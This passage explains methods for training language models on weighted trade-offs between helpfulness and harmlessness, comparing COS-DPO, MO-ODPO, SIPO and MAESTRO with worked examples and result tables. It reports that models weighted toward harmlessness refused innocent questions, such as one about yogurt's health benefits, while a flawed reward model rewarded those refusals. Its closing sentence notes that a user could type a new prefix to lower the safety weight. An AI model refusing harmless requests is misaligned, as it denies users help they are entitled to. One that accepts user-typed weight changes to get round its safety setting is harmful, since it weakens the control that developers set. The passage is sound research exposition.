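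Panacea, a method from Zhong and colleagues that Lee and colleagues describe, puts the weights into the model's parameters. Its low-rank adapters add up several fixed directions of change, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Panacea uses the weights as singular values in every adapted layer, so with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model applies the first objective's direction four times as strongly as the second's. One set of adapters therefore serves every trade-off, but it needs separate parameters for each objective.

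Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, supply the weights through added inputs. Their method, also known as HyperDPO, works as follows:

1. Small networks turn the weight vector into two matrices, whose product is a mask.
2. The mask multiplies a trainable block of eight "virtual tokens", which are vectors with no corresponding words.
3. The model reads this block before the prompt.

Each training step draws a new weight vector and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses for the separate objectives. This is the averaged loss from the previous section, so it too can undervalue a large safety gap.

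The table compares COS-DPO with two alternatives on a publicly available safety dataset labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each method produced 11 points on the front, and training used eight GPUs.

| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weight vector | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.169 | 26.2 |
| Two models, parameters averaged | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 4.8 |
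| COS-DPO | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.169 | 2.4 |

COS-DPO took about as long as one ordinary run, which averaged 2.4 hours (26.2 hours for 11 runs). On Alpaca, it matched the front from 11 separate models. However, these fronts measure loss on stored preference pairs, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is a poor guide to the quality of generated text. The comparison therefore shows that conditioning adds little training time, but not that it produces good answers.

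COS-DPO also lets a user change $\beta$ after training. The DPO loss depends only on $\beta$ times the log ratios, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every log ratio leaves the loss unchanged. Averaging the log-probabilities of the trained model and the reference model therefore gives the policy for twice the original $\beta$. For a language model, this again means running two models and mixing them token by token. Ren and colleagues demonstrated it only on a search-ranking task. A second version of the method takes a separate $\beta$ for each objective as input, and they tested that only on ranking too.

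### MO-ODPO: conditioning with fresh pairs

COS-DPO learns from stored pairs, so it has no way to see how its own responses change with the weights. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, combine weight conditioning with online DPO. Each step of their method, MO-ODPO, goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and a random weight vector.
2. Write the weights into the prompt and sample a pair of responses from the current policy.
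3. Score both responses with a separate reward model for each objective, and rescale each score to roughly 0 to 1.
4. Add up each response's scores using the weights. The response with the higher total becomes the chosen one.
5. Take a DPO step on the pair, with the weights still in the prompt.

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, A wins by 0.78 to 0.56. With 30% on helpfulness, B wins by 0.71 to 0.48. The label changes at a helpfulness weight of about 56%. The model can learn both labels without contradiction because the prompts differ.

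As in ordinary online DPO, only the order of the two totals enters the loss. The size of the gap on each objective still matters because it determines the weight at which the label changes, which is why the rescaling is necessary. If raw helpfulness scores differed by 4 and raw safety scores by 0.5 in the opposite direction, helpfulness would determine the label until its weight fell below 11%.

Gupta and colleagues report that MO-ODPO Pareto-dominates existing baselines on two benchmarks and that its behaviour changes readily with the objective weights. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it with low-rank adapters on Llama 2 7B but could not reproduce the spread-out Pareto front. They searched over learning rates, $\beta$ and the distribution of objective weights. The responses hardly changed with the weights, even after four passes over the data.

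Lee and colleagues suggest that MO-ODPO needs a starting model whose responses already vary along both objectives. If one response in a pair is better on both, every weight vector gives the same label, and the model learns nothing about the trade-off from that pair. They attribute the collapse to their own setting because Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters. But the starting model cannot be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method produced a wide front from Llama 2 7B with a similar prompt.

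The random weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates non-negative numbers that sum to one. Lowering its concentration parameter makes extreme weights more common. With two objectives, one gets more than 90% of the weight in 41% of draws at a concentration of 0.5, 20% at 1 and only 0.2% at 5. According to Lee and colleagues, MO-ODPO worked best with a concentration of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other, so the setting needs tuning for each task.

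### Conflicting pairs

A pair of responses conflicts when one response wins on one objective and the other wins on a different objective. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted conflicting pairs in two datasets in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. In BeaverTails, 53.8% of pairs conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer, the share rises from 11.9% with three qualities to 15.9% with four and 17.9% with five.

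Two unrelated labels would conflict on half of all pairs, so the BeaverTails figure is less dramatic than it looks. The conflict can be stronger among a model's own responses. When Lee and colleagues scored a fine-tuned model's answers to BeaverTails prompts, their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models gave opposite rankings for 74% of pairs.

Without the weights as input, a conflicting pair pulls the policy both ways. Let $m$ be the policy's margin for A over B, and suppose A wins on the first objective and B on the second. The gradient of the weighted DPO losses is

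$$-\big[w_1\,\sigma(-m) - w_2\,\sigma(m)\big]\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The first term raises the margin and the second lowers it. At the start of training, when $m=0$, the two terms cancel if their weights are equal, so the pair does not change the policy. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the net push towards A starts at 0.20, compared with 0.50 for a pair on which both objectives agree. The push falls to zero when the margin reaches 0.85.

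Li and colleagues measured the harm from conflicting pairs by training on equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They used MODPO and DPO soups, a method that trains one DPO model per objective and averages the parameters. The fronts got worse as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, the front from DPO soups was close to the performance of the untrained model.

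DPO soups trains each model on the labels for only one objective, so opposing gradients cannot fully explain this result. The conflict arises when the method averages the models. If the labels conflict on nearly every pair, one model learns roughly the reverse of the other, and averaging them cancels much of what they learned. Pairs on which the labels agree avoid this problem because both models learn the same improvement from them.

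Deleting the conflicting pairs is not a good solution either, because they make up over half of BeaverTails and contain the information about how the objectives trade off. Li and colleagues found that training with fewer conflicts generally produced higher but narrower fronts, so changing the weights had less effect.

### SIPO: a third response that beats both

Li and colleagues instead look for a response that is better than both A and B on every objective. Their method, SIPO, has the models write these responses themselves:

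1. Train one policy per objective with DPO.
2. For each conflicting pair, use MOD to combine the policies at six weight vectors and write new responses to the prompt.
3. Have one of the policies suggest improvements, then rewrite the responses accordingly.
4. Keep a response only if it beats both originals according to the implicit rewards of all the policies and of several parameter-averaged mixtures. If several pass, take the one with the highest average reward.
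5. Train each policy further, with the new response as the chosen one and each original as a rejected one. An NLL term, like the one in Iterative RPO, helps prevent forgetting.

Each pair now has the same preferred response under both objectives. SIPO produced 2,102 usable responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples and 369 from 582 HelpSteer examples.

With Llama 2 7B, SIPO's front was better than those of MODPO, DPO soups, the averaged DPO loss and MOD on both datasets. On BeaverTails, Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, on the scales of the two reward models used for evaluation. Removing the filter in step 4 hurt performance more than removing the rewriting. On pairs that did not conflict, SIPO brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD, so the gain seems to come from resolving conflicts.

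The new responses do not always meet SIPO's standard. On BeaverTails, the outside reward model scored them an average of 0.4 points lower for helpfulness than the original responses that annotators had found more helpful. The filter relies on the policies' implicit rewards, so it can accept responses that an independent judge would reject. The trained policies still became more helpful, perhaps because the new responses were so much safer that the policies could reach a given level of safety with less loss of helpfulness.

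SIPO ran for only one round and with only two objectives at a time. It still needs one policy per objective when generating text. Its new pairs could in principle train a weight-conditioned model, but pairs on which the objectives agree would not by themselves teach the model to respond to its weights.

Another option is to choose the training pairs more carefully. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) presents OGC-DPO, whose standard version can select conflicting pairs. On a safety dataset, two other selection methods improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, while OGC-DPO improved both. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine experimental settings and the best score on the weakest objective in seven of them.

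### Choosing the training weights adversarially

A weight-conditioned model trained on random weights can do well on average and still serve some users badly. Suppose 10% of weight vectors are hard. One policy earns a reward of 1.1 on the easy ones and 0.4 on the hard ones, while another earns 1.0 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 1.03 to 0.95, so ordinary training selects it even though it does worse on the hard weights.

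Lee and colleagues address this with MAESTRO, which updates the policy with PPO, not DPO. An adversary learns which weight vectors to train on, and the policy learns to do well on them:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dir}(a)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_w$ is the average weighted reward at weights $w$, and $a$ contains one concentration number $a_i$ per objective. Raising $a_i$ increases the average weight on objective $i$. Each iteration has four steps:

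1. Draw eight prompts and eight weight vectors from the current distribution, and generate a response for each.
2. Convert each reward to a smoothed rank within the batch, so that no objective dominates because of its scale, and compute the weighted score $R_j$.
3. Update the distribution by $a_i \leftarrow a_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and
$$g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(R_j-\bar R\big)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big)$$
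4. Draw weights from the new distribution for 64 prompts and update the policy with PPO on the weighted rewards.

The quantity $g_i$ measures whether responses score higher when objective $i$ has a high weight. If responses score poorly when helpfulness has a high weight, $g_i$ is negative for helpfulness, and the update makes high helpfulness weights more common. Using a distribution instead of the single worst weight vector keeps the training weights varied and stops them from jumping between extremes.

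A policy can score low even when it has no room to improve. If a model can score (10, 0) or (0, 10) on two objectives, the best possible weighted reward is 10 when one objective has all the weight but only 5 when the weights are equal. The adversary would therefore choose equal weights even against a perfect policy. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable reward would avoid this, but estimating that reward would require separate training runs.

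The table gives results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails with Llama 2 7B, with rewards averaged over five seeds. Bone Soups is a version of Rewarded Soups that trains each model on a skewed mixture of the objectives. Rewards-in-Context puts target reward values in the prompt and trains by supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Weighted reward at the worst weights | GPU-hours |
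|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO scored best on every measure, and its advantage was largest at the worst weights, as intended. Its front was at least as good as that of 11 separate PPO policies, one for each weight vector, which took 101.9 GPU-hours to train. The Panacea result comes from Lee and colleagues' reimplementation, so it may understate the original's performance.

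Much of this advantage may come from training a prompt-conditioned model with PPO rather than from the adversary. When Lee and colleagues replaced the adversary with fixed distributions, the front for helpfulness and harmlessness on a second dataset worsened only modestly, but the front for humour and helpfulness worsened much more. A concentration of 5 was the best fixed choice for the first pair of objectives and the worst for the second, so the adversary's main practical benefit is avoiding a search for the right distribution.

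MAESTRO helps little when the objectives hardly conflict. In a summarisation task scored on quality and faithfulness to the source, its hypervolume was 1.48, compared with 1.47 for Bone Soups, and it came third on average weighted reward. The two reward models ranked responses almost independently, which left little trade-off to learn.

The model learned something general about following weights. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it also responded to prompts about humour and helpfulness, and its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's. A method like MO-ODPO could use the same adversary because it also draws a weight vector at every step. Lee and colleagues did not test that combination.

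### Whether people see the difference

No people judged the models' responses for the COS-DPO, SIPO and MAESTRO fronts. A front made from reward-model scores shows that the scores change with the weights, but not that people would notice the change or agree that it matches the request.

Lee and colleagues took a useful first step by rescoring the responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed. The new scores also revealed a fault in the original harmlessness model on the second dataset. When harmlessness had a high weight, policies refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them.

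One of their examples shows why a person might disagree with a good score. They asked MAESTRO which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed several. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. The middle response is arguably both the most helpful answer and the safest useful one, so a user who asked for "100% harmless" might still be disappointed by the refusal.

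The percentages are as hard to interpret as any other weights, since "80% harmless" does not describe a measurable share of the response. Users also may not know which percentages they want. *Spectral Souping* (2026) points out that a new user's weights are generally unknown in advance and difficult to estimate during training.

A direct test would be to show people responses written at different weights, without revealing the weights, and ask which is safer or more helpful. If the model follows the weights, people's ratings should change steadily as the weights do. A second test would be to let people set the weights themselves and check whether they prefer the result to the default. Developers would also need to decide who may change the safety weight. If the model reads its weights as ordinary text, a user could try to lower that weight by typing a new prefix.
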